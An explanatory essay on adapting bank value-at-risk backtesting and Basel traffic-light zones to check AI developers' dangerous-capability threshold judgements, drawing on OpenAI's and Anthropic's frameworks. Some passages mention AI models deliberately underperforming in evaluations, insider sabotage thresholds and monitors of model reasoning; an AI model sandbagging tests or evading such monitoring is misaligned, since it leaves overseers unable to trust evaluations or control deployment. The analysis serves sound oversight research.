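# What bank market-risk backtesting suggests for validating AI capability thresholds

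## Value-at-risk, backtesting and AI capability thresholds

Backtesting compares forecasts with the outcomes that followed, using data that played no part in building the forecasting method. Banks that use their own statistical methods to set capital for trading losses backtest year-round. They forecast how much they could lose by the end of the next day, record what they did lose, and face a penalty if losses exceed the forecasts too often.

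Developers of advanced AI models also make forecasts, though they seldom call them that. Before releasing a new AI model, a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the AI model could cause severe harm or help a person cause it, for instance by building a biological weapon. The company then declares whether the AI model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a stated level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. This threshold judgement is in effect a claim about what people could do with the AI model once they had it. Nobody routinely counts how many of these claims turned out wrong. Bank regulators have required that kind of count since the late 1990s, so their rules are a natural place to look for a method, and perhaps for warnings.

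### The trading book and value-at-risk

A bank keeps most of its loans in its banking book, where it expects to hold them until the borrowers repay. Its trading book contains shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) that the bank holds to resell, to profit from price movements or to offset other trades. The bank revalues the trading book at market prices every evening, and the change in value since the previous evening is the day's profit or loss. The bank can therefore check a forecast about the trading book against a numerical result within a day.

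A bank's risk model is its quantitative method for forecasting trading losses, and the usual forecast is value-at-risk, or VaR. The Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards that national supervisors apply. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes VaR as an estimate of what a bank could lose on a set of positions, through general market movements, over a given period and at a given level of confidence. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $2 million, its risk model estimates a 1% chance of losing more than $2 million by tomorrow evening.

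Suppose a bank holds $100 million of shares, and the daily changes in their value have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1%, or $1 million. If the changes average zero and follow a normal distribution, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the one-day 99% VaR is $2.33 million. A day with a $3 million loss is called an exception because the loss exceeds VaR, while a day with a $1.9 million loss is within the forecast. Over a year of about 250 trading days, the bank should expect two or three exceptions even if its risk model is perfect. VaR does not limit how large the losses on those days can be, and a $2.4 million loss and a $40 million loss each count as one exception.

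Now suppose the market has become more volatile and the true standard deviation is $1.24 million, but the bank's risk model still assumes $1 million. The $2.33 million limit then equals only 1.88 standard deviations and covers about 97% of days instead of 99%, so the bank should expect seven or eight exceptions a year. The committee used these same two percentiles to point out that, although they are close, an accurate risk measure would be nearly 25% larger. No single day would reveal the error, because a $3 million loss can also occur when the model is accurate, so the bank can detect it only by counting exceptions.

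### Capital, and why the regulators wanted a check

A bank funds itself mostly with money it has to repay, such as deposits and bonds. Capital is the funding it does not have to repay, chiefly its shareholders' investment and retained profits. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $92 million has $8 million of capital. If the assets lose $5 million in value, the shareholders bear the loss and depositors can still be repaid in full. If the assets lose $10 million, they no longer cover the debts. Capital absorbs losses but does not prevent them, and regulators require more of it where the risks are larger.

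In January 1996 the Basle committee introduced the first separate international capital requirement for market risk. It let banks calculate the requirement with their own risk models, subject to supervisors' approval. The calculation starts from a ten-day 99% VaR and applies a multiplier, normally 3. For the bank in the example, if each day's result is independent of the last, the ten-day VaR is about 3.16 (the square root of ten) times the one-day VaR of $2.33 million. The requirement is then 3 × 3.16 × $2.33 million, or about $22.1 million. With the correct standard deviation it would be about $27.4 million.

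The faulty risk model thus lets the bank hold $5.3 million less capital. Capital is an expensive way to fund a bank because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do, so a bank that forecasts too little risk saves money until someone notices. Even an honest bank has less reason to look for errors that save it money. Many commenters on the 1995 draft had pressed for strong incentives to keep improving risk models, and the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision concluded that backtesting offered the best opportunity to provide them.

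Under the 1996 framework a bank counts its exceptions every quarter, over the latest twelve months. The count uses one-day VaR, because in ten days a trading bank changes its positions so much that the forecast and the outcome would describe different portfolios. Depending on the count, which sorts banks into green, yellow and red zones, the supervisor may do nothing, ask questions, raise the capital requirement or forbid the use of the risk model. (Later rules added stressed VaR, calculated with data from a past crisis, to the capital requirement.)

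The committee acknowledged that such a count cannot cleanly separate accurate risk models from inaccurate ones, but went ahead because it considered a clear though imperfect framework "preferable to a purely judgmental standard". AI developers still mostly use judgmental standards.

### Capability thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic published the first company framework for capability thresholds in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these documents. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 and calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

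OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for each kind. An AI model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it opens up a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

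| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or with the right equipment completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Without human intervention, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
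| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, or for several months produces generational improvements in a fifth of the time they took in 2024 |

OpenAI first runs automated evaluations, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that signals that the AI model may have crossed the real threshold. Staff compile the scores into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the AI model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. OpenAI describes the determination as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, so the scores alone do not settle it. At the High threshold, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the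 AI model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and it is supposed to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, based on the group's recommendations.

OpenAI also allows for the limits of its own tests. Their results depend on elicitation, the effort made to draw out an AI model's abilities (for example, by providing better tools or more computing time, or by testing a version that does not refuse). OpenAI treats the ability found in any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later achieve. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, adds that some tests can help to rule out that an AI model has reached a threshold but cannot establish that it has. Where OpenAI could not rule this out, it has sometimes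 treated the AI model as having crossed the threshold. OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it introduced the companion document in May.

OpenAI went through this whole sequence in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in an unreleased AI model, Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The company tightened network access and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and set monitors to check Astra's reasoning for risky actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, posted on 18 August, set out further work on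 monitoring, alignment and the security of research environments. On the same day Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* and that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with strengthened protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

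Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. An AI model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. Another threshold concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy inside an important organisation, such as an AI company, that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences.

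The remaining threshold is for automated research. Anthropic will consider it crossed if AI models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for at most about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. The company reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

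None of the four has a decisive test score. Anthropic dropped prespecified evaluations in version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024. It said that predefined tests could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. The same revision removed some numerical rules, including a requirement to spend 1% of compute on elicitation. Version 3.0, in February 2026, made Risk Reports central to the policy. Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months, setting out the evidence about what its AI models can do, the safeguards in place, whether it thinks it has crossed any threshold, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision.

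Each Risk Report must also look back, which is the closest the policy comes to a backtest. Anthropic has to report goals it missed and changes to its safeguards, and discuss whether certain decisions to use AI models internally still appear reasonable given new information. About once a year, an outside party reviews the company's compliance, but only with the procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Readers could learn a good deal from the reports without learning how often Anthropic's threshold judgements had been right. Williams and Freund welcome the reports for increasing transparency, but object that outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic will in effect assess itself.

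### A correspondence to test

The word "model" means different things in banking and AI. A bank's risk model is a method for making forecasts about its trading book. In AI, the counterpart of the risk model is the evaluation together with the inference that people draw from it, and the counterpart of the trading book is the AI model.

| Bank | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Trading book | AI model |
| Risk model | Dangerous-capability evaluation and the inference drawn from it |
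| VaR forecast | Threshold judgement |
| Next day's profit or loss | What the AI model later proves able to do, or to help people do |
| Exception | Miss: a threshold judgement later shown to be wrong |
| Capital | Safeguards |

In the Astra case, the tests and expert assessments correspond to the risk model, the 7 August statement to the forecast, and the monitoring to capital. It would be a miss if someone showed that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed at High, could already do what the Critical definition describes.

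This correspondence is a hypothesis, and the best argument for it is that the incentives match. A bank saves capital by forecasting small losses, and a developer saves time and computing power, and may avoid a halt, by concluding that its AI model is below a threshold. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has acknowledged this incentive, giving as one reason for its 2026 rewrite that burdensome consequences had discouraged it from declaring a threshold crossed.

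Other parts of the table fit less well. VaR comes with a probability, so one can calculate how many exceptions to expect, but threshold judgements normally come with none. There are also few threshold judgements. With two to four Risk Reports a year and four thresholds in each, Anthropic would make eight to sixteen judgements a year and need between 16 and 31 years to accumulate the 250 outcomes that a bank collects in one. Updates between reports would speed this up a little, but the judgements within one report are hardly independent of each other. Finally, a VaR exception is always a loss larger than forecast, whereas a wrong threshold judgement can also be a false alarm.

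The last row of the table may be the weakest. Capital absorbs a trading loss without reducing it, so the loss can still be counted. Safeguards work by preventing harm, which also removes much of the evidence about whether the judgement was right. Similarly, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reserves the term "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, and excludes those that do not themselves reduce the risk, such as transferring it to someone else. Bank capital, considered purely as a cushion, would also be excluded.

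### Earlier borrowings from bank regulation

Others have already proposed that AI developers learn from older industries. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) observes that developers had applied few of the principles that other safety-critical industries had refined over decades, and proposes a scheme built on them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites both nuclear reactor safety studies and Basel III, the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, identifies finance as another field where risks change fast. It recommends giving each type of risk a named owner and having the owners meet regularly as a committee. This is sensible advice, but regular meetings don't by themselves show whether the committee's forecasts are accurate.

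The most detailed borrowing from bank regulation is in Mehta (2026), *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, which proposes AI counterparts for six features of Basel III, from capital buffers to the "living wills" in which banks plan their own orderly closure. "Macro-prudential" refers to risks that build up across a whole sector rather than in one firm. The proposal covers AI models that developers use internally and gives each one three scores. Effective Compute-at-Risk is a proxy for the damage an AI model could do if it went wrong. It is the computing power used in training, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 for autonomy and another for reach. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the hours experts have spent attacking the AI model, with less weight given to testers who have little independence or access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently the AI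 model behaves safely under pressure. AI models with worse scores face tighter controls, much as banks with riskier assets must hold more capital.

In Mehta's invented example, an AI model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations has an autonomy factor of 0.70 and a reach factor of 0.15, which gives a score of 3.15 × 10²⁵. The autonomy estimate is uncertain because the developer has disclosed little about the AI model's access to tools, so the rules require the cautious end of each range. Those values, 0.85 and 0.25, raise the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. Testers have logged 1,680 hours, but these count as only 588 after weighting, short of the required 1,000. The robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75. The developer must isolate the AI model from most of the network, stop expanding its use and submit to an independent evaluation.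 All the cut-offs are illustrative, but the rule that developers face stricter treatment for withholding information is attractive, and few company frameworks have anything like it.

Mehta acknowledges that the comparison has limits, since a capability has no balance sheet for an auditor to check, no market continuously reprices a developer's risk, and no central bank can step in after a failure. Mehta also anticipates the objection that ratios and tiers might make guesses look rigorous, and answers that pilot exercises would calibrate the scores and could show them to be wrong. However, the exercises Mehta describes simulate emergencies, such as an insider stealing an AI model, and measure how quickly participants sort reports, contain the damage and disclose it. They could show that the response is too slow, but not whether 0.62 was the right robustness score, because Mehta never proposes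 comparing an AI model's scores with what the model later did.

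## Stating a threshold judgement so that it can be proved wrong

Nobody has said what Mehta's robustness score of 0.62 predicts, so it cannot turn out wrong the way a VaR forecast can. When the bank in the earlier example reports a one-day 99% VaR of $2.33 million, it specifies a number, a horizon (tomorrow evening), a probability and an outcome that anyone can look up afterwards (the trading book's profit or loss).

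Specifying the number, horizon, probability and outcome makes a forecast harder to defend after the event. Without a number, a bank could say it had expected "moderate" losses, which fits almost any day. Without a horizon, it could answer a $3 million loss by saying that prices would recover by Friday. If it gave no probability, nobody could tell whether seven such losses in a year were too many. And if it had not fixed the outcome in advance, it could pick whichever of its profit figures best fit the forecast. In practice, banks had the most trouble with the outcome.

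### Which profit and loss?

A bank calculates VaR from its end-of-day positions, assuming that they stay fixed while prices move. The next day's actual profit or loss also includes the results of new trades and the fees and commissions customers pay, which the risk model doesn't try to forecast. When the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision wrote its 1996 rules, some people argued that this "contaminated" the actual results and made them unfit for testing VaR. Others thought that risk measures should be tested against actual results because those mattered most to a bank.

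Including fee income in a backtest tends to hide a risk model's faults. The faulty risk model in the earlier example should produce seven or eight exceptions a year because the true standard deviation is $1.24 million. If the bank also earns a steady $500,000 a day in fees, its positions have to lose more than $2.83 million before the total loss exceeds VaR. That happens on about 1.1% of days, or 2.8 times a year, which is roughly what an accurate risk model would produce with no fees.

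Trading during the day can instead make an accurate risk model look wrong. Suppose that last night's positions lose $1.9 million, which is within VaR, and a trader loses another $800,000 on shares bought that morning. The total loss of $2.7 million exceeds VaR, although the model covered only last night's positions.

The cleaner comparison uses hypothetical profit and loss, which the bank calculates by revaluing last night's positions at tonight's prices, assuming no trades in between. But this also misses losses from trading during the day. A desk that takes large positions every morning and sells them by evening would have a tiny VaR and no hypothetical losses beyond it, however much money it actually lost. In 1996 the committee therefore urged banks to develop the ability to test against both figures, and let national supervisors decide which to emphasise.

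Most banks went on using the contaminated figure. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2011), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, searched the annual reports of the 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks reported excluding both fees and intraday revenue, though the true share may be somewhat higher because the researchers treated a bank's data as contaminated if the bank did not describe it. Banks that reported excluding both averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, against 2.14 for banks that included both. Differences between the two groups of banks could explain some of the gap, but clean data was still associated with about 1.7 more exceptions a year after Frésard and colleagues controlled for size, trading activity, country and year. When American regulators proposed clean data in 2006, most of the leading US banks agreed that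 it made more sense but objected that it would be extremely burdensome.

The Spanish bank La Caixa published both counts, so the two can be compared within a single bank. In 2007 it had eight exceptions on clean hypothetical results and three on actual results that included fees. In 2008 it had five on hypothetical results and nine on actual results. A bank free to choose which count to report each year could have reported three and then five, instead of eight and then nine.

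The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since January 2023, removes that choice. Banks must leave fees and commissions out of both figures, count the exceptions on each separately, and use the larger count. A bank with four exceptions on actual results and six on hypothetical results therefore has six, even if they fell on ten different days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* repeats the 1996 arguments almost word for word, but the committee now requires both tests, which it once only urged banks to develop. Using the larger count makes sense because the two tests find different faults, so good hypothetical results do not excuse a bank's losses on actual ones.

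### When the figure is missing

If a bank cannot produce a profit figure or a VaR for a particular day, perhaps because a computer system failed, that day counts as an exception. The Basel Committee gives no reason for this rule, but a plausible one is that leaving these days out could hide exceptions. Suppose a bank has seven days of excessive losses and its valuation system fails on three of them. If missing days were left out, the bank would report only four exceptions and avoid the higher capital requirement that begins at five. Systems and price feeds are also probably most likely to fail when markets are in turmoil, so even a bank that wasn't trying to hide losses would lose some of its worst days from the record.

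The rule gives a bank a strong reason to keep its records in order. With an accurate risk model, an ordinary day has a 1% chance of being an exception, so one outage adds as much to the count as a hundred ordinary days would on average. Britain's version, in the rulebook of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the national bank supervisor, has the same provision and takes effect in January 2027. It also requires a bank to report and explain an exception within five business days. To leave an exception out of the count for capital purposes, a bank needs the supervisor's permission and must show, among other things, that its risk model was not at fault.

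### Three questions about a threshold

People who disagree about a threshold judgement may be disagreeing about any of three things:

- whether the evaluation measures the ability that the threshold describes (a multiple-choice virology exam, for instance, may reveal little about skill in a laboratory);
- whether the threshold judgement proves right, so that an AI model declared below the threshold really is below it;
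- whether the threshold is in the right place, so that stronger safeguards begin at the level of ability where they should.

Backtesting can show whether judgements prove right. It also gives some evidence about the evaluation. If AI models with low scores keep turning out to have the dangerous ability, something is wrong with the test or with how people read it. A record of correct judgements is much weaker evidence that the test works, because a worthless test that always gives low scores will have a perfect record as long as every AI model is in fact below the threshold.

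A record of outcomes cannot show where the threshold should be. A year of trading results may show that a bank's supposed 99% VaR covers only 97% of days, but not whether regulators should require 99%, 95% or 99.9%. The 1996 committee took 99% from the capital rules and designed the test to match, though it acknowledged the argument that lower percentiles are easier to estimate reliably.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk limits chosen in other industries. American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Accident statistics can show whether an airline or a power station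 keeps within its limit, but choosing the limit means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should count, and what to do when all of these are uncertain.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk they would accept, and then use that limit to help set capability thresholds. For example, a company could cap the increase in the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Koessler and colleagues would still base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. Backtesting might improve those estimates, but someone would still have to choose the cap, and they think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

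### What could show a judgement wrong

The outcome used to check a threshold judgement also needs to be fixed in advance, because conditions after release differ from those in the test. A developer tests one version of an AI model with one set of tools. After release, the developer updates the model, users build better tools around it, and safeguards block some of what people try to do. The safeguards can hide a wrong judgement about the model's ability, much as fee income can hide a bad risk model at a bank. The new tools can make a judgement look wrong even though it was right about the version tested, just as intraday trading can make a good risk model look wrong.

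The closest equivalent to hypothetical profit and loss is the result of a later test on a frozen copy of the AI model with its safeguards off. Actual profit and loss corresponds to what people manage to do with the released product. As in banking, both are worth recording, because testing the frozen copy would not show what users achieve with a later update, and the released product may appear harmless only because its safeguards work.

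The table ranks four kinds of evidence by how well they would serve as the deciding outcome, which is named beforehand and settles whether a judgement was a miss. The delays are rough estimates based on the work involved.

| Rank | Outcome | Likely delay | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uplift trial | Six months to more than a year | Harmless stand-in tasks; volunteers unlike real attackers; a comparison group with access to other AI models |
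| 2 | Outside evaluator's result | Weeks to months | Limited time or access; safeguards left on; a different version of the AI model |
| 3 | Better elicitation later | Days to years | Tools invented since the judgement; a developer that controls how hard it looks |
| 4 | Documented misuse | Months to years, or never | Safeguards; secrecy; attackers who used several tools or could have succeeded anyway |

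An uplift trial compares people who have the AI model with people who have only other resources. It comes first because the judgement is usually about what people could do with the model's help, and the trial observes people using it. Some thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, are about what a model can do without human intervention. For those, an outside evaluator's test of the task itself would be more direct and should come first.

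Later elicitation takes few resources and can greatly raise an AI model's measured capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of whether AI models could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of them. When Project Naptime's researchers gave the same AI model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. This was not a miss, because nobody had made a threshold judgement from the 5% result. But unless a judgement specifies the tools and the number of attempts, people can keep arguing about whether such a result refutes it. Later elicitation ranks below an outside evaluator's result because a developer that would rather not find a miss can stop looking.

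Documented misuse comes last because it can show that an AI model has the ability in question but not that it lacks it. One well-documented attack would be more convincing than any trial. But if no attack comes to light, the model may lack the ability, the safeguards may have worked, nobody may have tried, or the authorities may be keeping quiet. A deciding outcome has to arrive by a known date whether the judgement was right or wrong, which may not happen with misuse. It is better to treat misuse as an override, so that a confirmed case counts as a miss whatever the other evidence shows.

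### The assumptions behind a judgement

A miss shows that something went wrong, but not what. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose a list that would help to find out. Working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, they argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an AI model that already exists, they name three:

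- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the AI model could cause harm.
- The test tasks are good proxies, which means that an AI model that fails them cannot do the dangerous task either. If there is some other route to the dangerous task that avoids the skills tested, a failed test proves little.
- The evaluators have drawn out the AI model's full ability.

Developers also use evaluations to judge whether it is safe to build the next AI model. They look for precursors, which are easier abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart name seven assumptions behind this approach. Three extend the list above to future threats and to precursors. The other four are that the dangerous ability cannot appear without the precursor, that the gap between the two is wide enough for evaluators to notice in time, that developers track everything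 that makes AI models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify the assumptions about existing AI models where the danger is human misuse, since evaluators then only have to find what attackers could find. They see no clear way to do so where an AI model might cause harm on its own, because the model could find routes to harm that no human thought of or deliberately do badly in tests. They propose that outside experts review the justifications, and that development of high-risk systems stop unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also believe that several of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so the rule would stop a good deal of development if regulators applied it strictly. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that stopping would do more harm, could accept their whole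 list of assumptions and still reject the rule.

Even without the rule, the list would be useful in a backtest, because a developer that had written down its assumptions could find out which one had failed. The list can't replace a backtest, because experts can be persuaded by a mistaken justification, and only an outcome will reveal the mistake. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluators might earn some confidence through a good forecasting record, but that no such records existed in 2024 and that AI models might become dangerous before there had been enough generations of them to build such a record.

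Their other paper raises a more basic objection, that evaluations can show what an AI model can do but cannot establish an upper limit. If so, no evaluation could fully support a judgement that a model is below a threshold. VaR suggests a partial answer, because it isn't an upper limit either. A bank states that it expects its losses to exceed VaR on 1% of days. A developer could likewise state a 10% chance that its judgement is wrong, without claiming to have found the limit of the model's ability.

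Backtesting offers no safeguard against an AI model that deliberately does badly. If the model did so in both the original evaluation and the follow-up test, the two results would agree and the record would show no miss. A bank is less exposed to this problem because market prices are not set to make its risk model look accurate.

### A register entry

Suppose a developer announces that its new AI model "does not significantly help novices" to make biological weapons. This claim is hard to test because it doesn't specify who counts as a novice, how much help would be significant, what the help is measured against, or by when the answer would be known. Saying more cautiously that the developer "cannot rule out" significant help is no easier to test. A bank can never rule out a loss above its VaR, so it would be uninformative for the bank to say that it can't.

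Before release, the developer could instead make an entry in a public register kept by an independent registrar. The AI model and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI model | Version 1, frozen on 1 March 2027, with refusals removed and a published list of tools |
| Forecast | In the deciding trial, the share of novices who complete the tasks will be less than 10 percentage points higher with the AI model than without it |
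| Probability | 90% |
| Horizon | Result due by 1 March 2028 |
| Elicitation budget | 400 hours of expert work and $200,000 of computing to prepare the AI model and its instructions |
| Deciding outcome | Randomised trial by a named outside laboratory. 200 science graduates without laboratory experience attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills; half have the AI model, and half have web search with AI tools blocked |
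| Fallback | If the trial fails, a named evaluator tests the frozen copy against a pass mark fixed on the day of entry |
| Missing data | If neither produces a result by the deadline, the entry counts as a miss, marked "no result" |
| Override | A case of real misuse confirmed by an independent panel counts as a miss |
| Assumptions | Threats considered, reasons for trusting the proxy tasks, and reasons for thinking the elicitation adequate |

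The developer forecasts the result that the trial will report, because nobody can observe the AI model's true effect directly, so the forecast has to allow for chance. Suppose 20% of the novices without the AI model complete the tasks. If the AI model gives no help, a trial of this size will still report a gap of 10 points or more about 4% of the time, so a developer certain that its AI model was useless should put the chance of a gap below 10 points at 96%, not 100%. If the true gap is 20 points, the trial will report a gap of 10 points or more about 94% of the time. If the true gap is exactly 10 points, it will do so about half the time. A larger trial would separate these cases better but cost more.

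Stating the elicitation budget in advance prevents the kind of argument that the GPT-4 Turbo result could have caused. If someone later gets much better results with ten times the budget, the registrar should record and publish them, but they don't prove the forecast wrong, because it covered only the stated budget. This gives the developer a reason to set the budget too low, so reviewers should compare it with what a plausible attacker could spend and refuse any entry whose budget falls well short.

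The missing-data rule transfers less well, because a bank seldom lacks a day's figure, whereas trials run late, lose their funding or recruit too few people. If eight of a developer's ten entries ended without a result, readers would learn a lot about its planning but almost nothing about its forecasts from a bare count of eight misses. The entry therefore has a fallback and a separate mark for missing results. Dropping unfinished entries would be worse than counting them as misses, because the developer controls access to the frozen copy and could prevent an awkward result by withholding it. The registrar could excuse an entry on terms like those in the PRA Rulebook if the developer showed that it had not caused the failure.

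A single trial, even if properly completed, cannot refute the 90% probability. A developer whose probabilities are accurate should still expect to be wrong on one in ten such entries, just as a bank with an accurate risk model should expect two or three exceptions a year.

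## Counting misses and setting the traffic-light zones

A bank's supervisor should not worry about three exceptions in a year but clearly should worry about 20. To decide where between those numbers to start worrying, the supervisor needs to know how often an accurate risk model would produce each count by chance.

### The zones for 250 days

If a risk model's coverage is exactly 99% and the days are independent of each other, every day has a 1% chance of being an exception. The chance of a year with no exceptions is 0.99 multiplied by itself 250 times, or 8.1%. For exactly one exception, one day has to go wrong and the other 249 have to go right, and the bad day could be any of the 250, so the chance is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99^249, or 20.5%. The same reasoning gives the binomial formula for any number of exceptions k:

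P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding the probabilities for 0 through k exceptions gives the chance of k exceptions or fewer.

| Exceptions | Chance of exactly this many | Chance of this many or fewer | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 8.11% | Green |
| 1 | 20.5% | 28.58% | Green |
| 2 | 25.7% | 54.32% | Green |
| 3 | 21.5% | 75.81% | Green |
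| 4 | 13.4% | 89.22% | Green |
| 5 | 6.7% | 95.88% | Yellow |
| 6 | 2.7% | 98.63% | Yellow |
| 7 | 1.0% | 99.60% | Yellow |
| 8 | 0.3% | 99.89% | Yellow |
| 9 | 0.1% | 99.97% | Yellow |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 99.99% | Red |

The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision started the yellow zone at the lowest number of exceptions for which the probability that an accurate model produces that many or fewer is at least 95%. That number is five, because the probability for four is 89.22%. The red zone starts at ten exceptions, where the probability reaches 99.99%. The Committee now calls the yellow zone amber but has kept the boundaries.

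The yellow zone starts at five exceptions, and an accurate risk model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more. This false-alarm rate is higher than the 5% that the 95% figure seems to imply. For the red zone, the rate is about one in 4,000.

### Why the committee refused a single cut-off

With a count like this, a supervisor can reject an accurate risk model because of bad luck (a type 1 error) or accept an inaccurate one because of good luck (a type 2 error). The committee published the rates of both errors for every possible cut-off, and four cut-offs are enough to show the problem.

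| Reject at | Accurate risk model rejected | 98% coverage accepted | 97% coverage accepted | 96% coverage accepted | 95% coverage accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 45.5% | 19.5% |

As the cut-off rises down the table, fewer accurate risk models fail and more inaccurate ones pass. A cut-off of three would reject nearly half of all accurate models. A cut-off of ten would reject almost none of them, but it would accept nearly four-fifths of models with 97% coverage, like the faulty one in the earlier example. The committee concluded that no single cut-off kept both errors low, so it used two.

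Suppose a supervisor oversees 100 banks, of which 90 have accurate risk models and ten have models with 97% coverage. In an average year, about ten of the accurate banks and nine of the faulty ones would have five or more exceptions, so a supervisor who treated all of them as faulty would be wrong about half the time. About two of the faulty banks would have ten or more exceptions, and almost certainly none of the accurate banks would. The supervisor can therefore reasonably presume that a bank in the red zone has a faulty model, but should ask a bank in the yellow zone for more information before deciding. The committee did, however, put the burden of proof in the yellow zone on the bank, which has to show that its model is sound to avoid a penalty.

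### Kupiec's coverage test

The zones were built for one sample size and one level of coverage. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test that works for any. It compares how likely the observed count would be if the true exception rate equalled the observed rate with how likely it would be at the promised rate:

LR = 2 × [x × ln(r/p) + (n − x) × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))]

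Here n is the number of days, x the number of exceptions, r the observed rate (x/n), p the promised rate, and ln the natural logarithm. The statistic is zero when the two rates are equal, because both logarithms are then zero, and it grows as the rates move apart in either direction. In large samples, an accurate risk model produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual critical value.

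For eight exceptions in 250 days, the observed rate is 3.2% and the promised rate 1%:

- 8 × ln(0.032/0.01) = 9.31
- 242 × ln(0.968/0.99) = −5.44
- LR = 2 × (9.31 − 5.44), or about 7.7

This is well above 3.84, so the supervisor rejects the claim of 99% coverage. Seven exceptions give 5.5 and six give 3.6, which puts the cut-off at seven. (A survey by a Federal Reserve economist, Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, puts the common threshold at eight, but the formula already leads to rejection at seven.)

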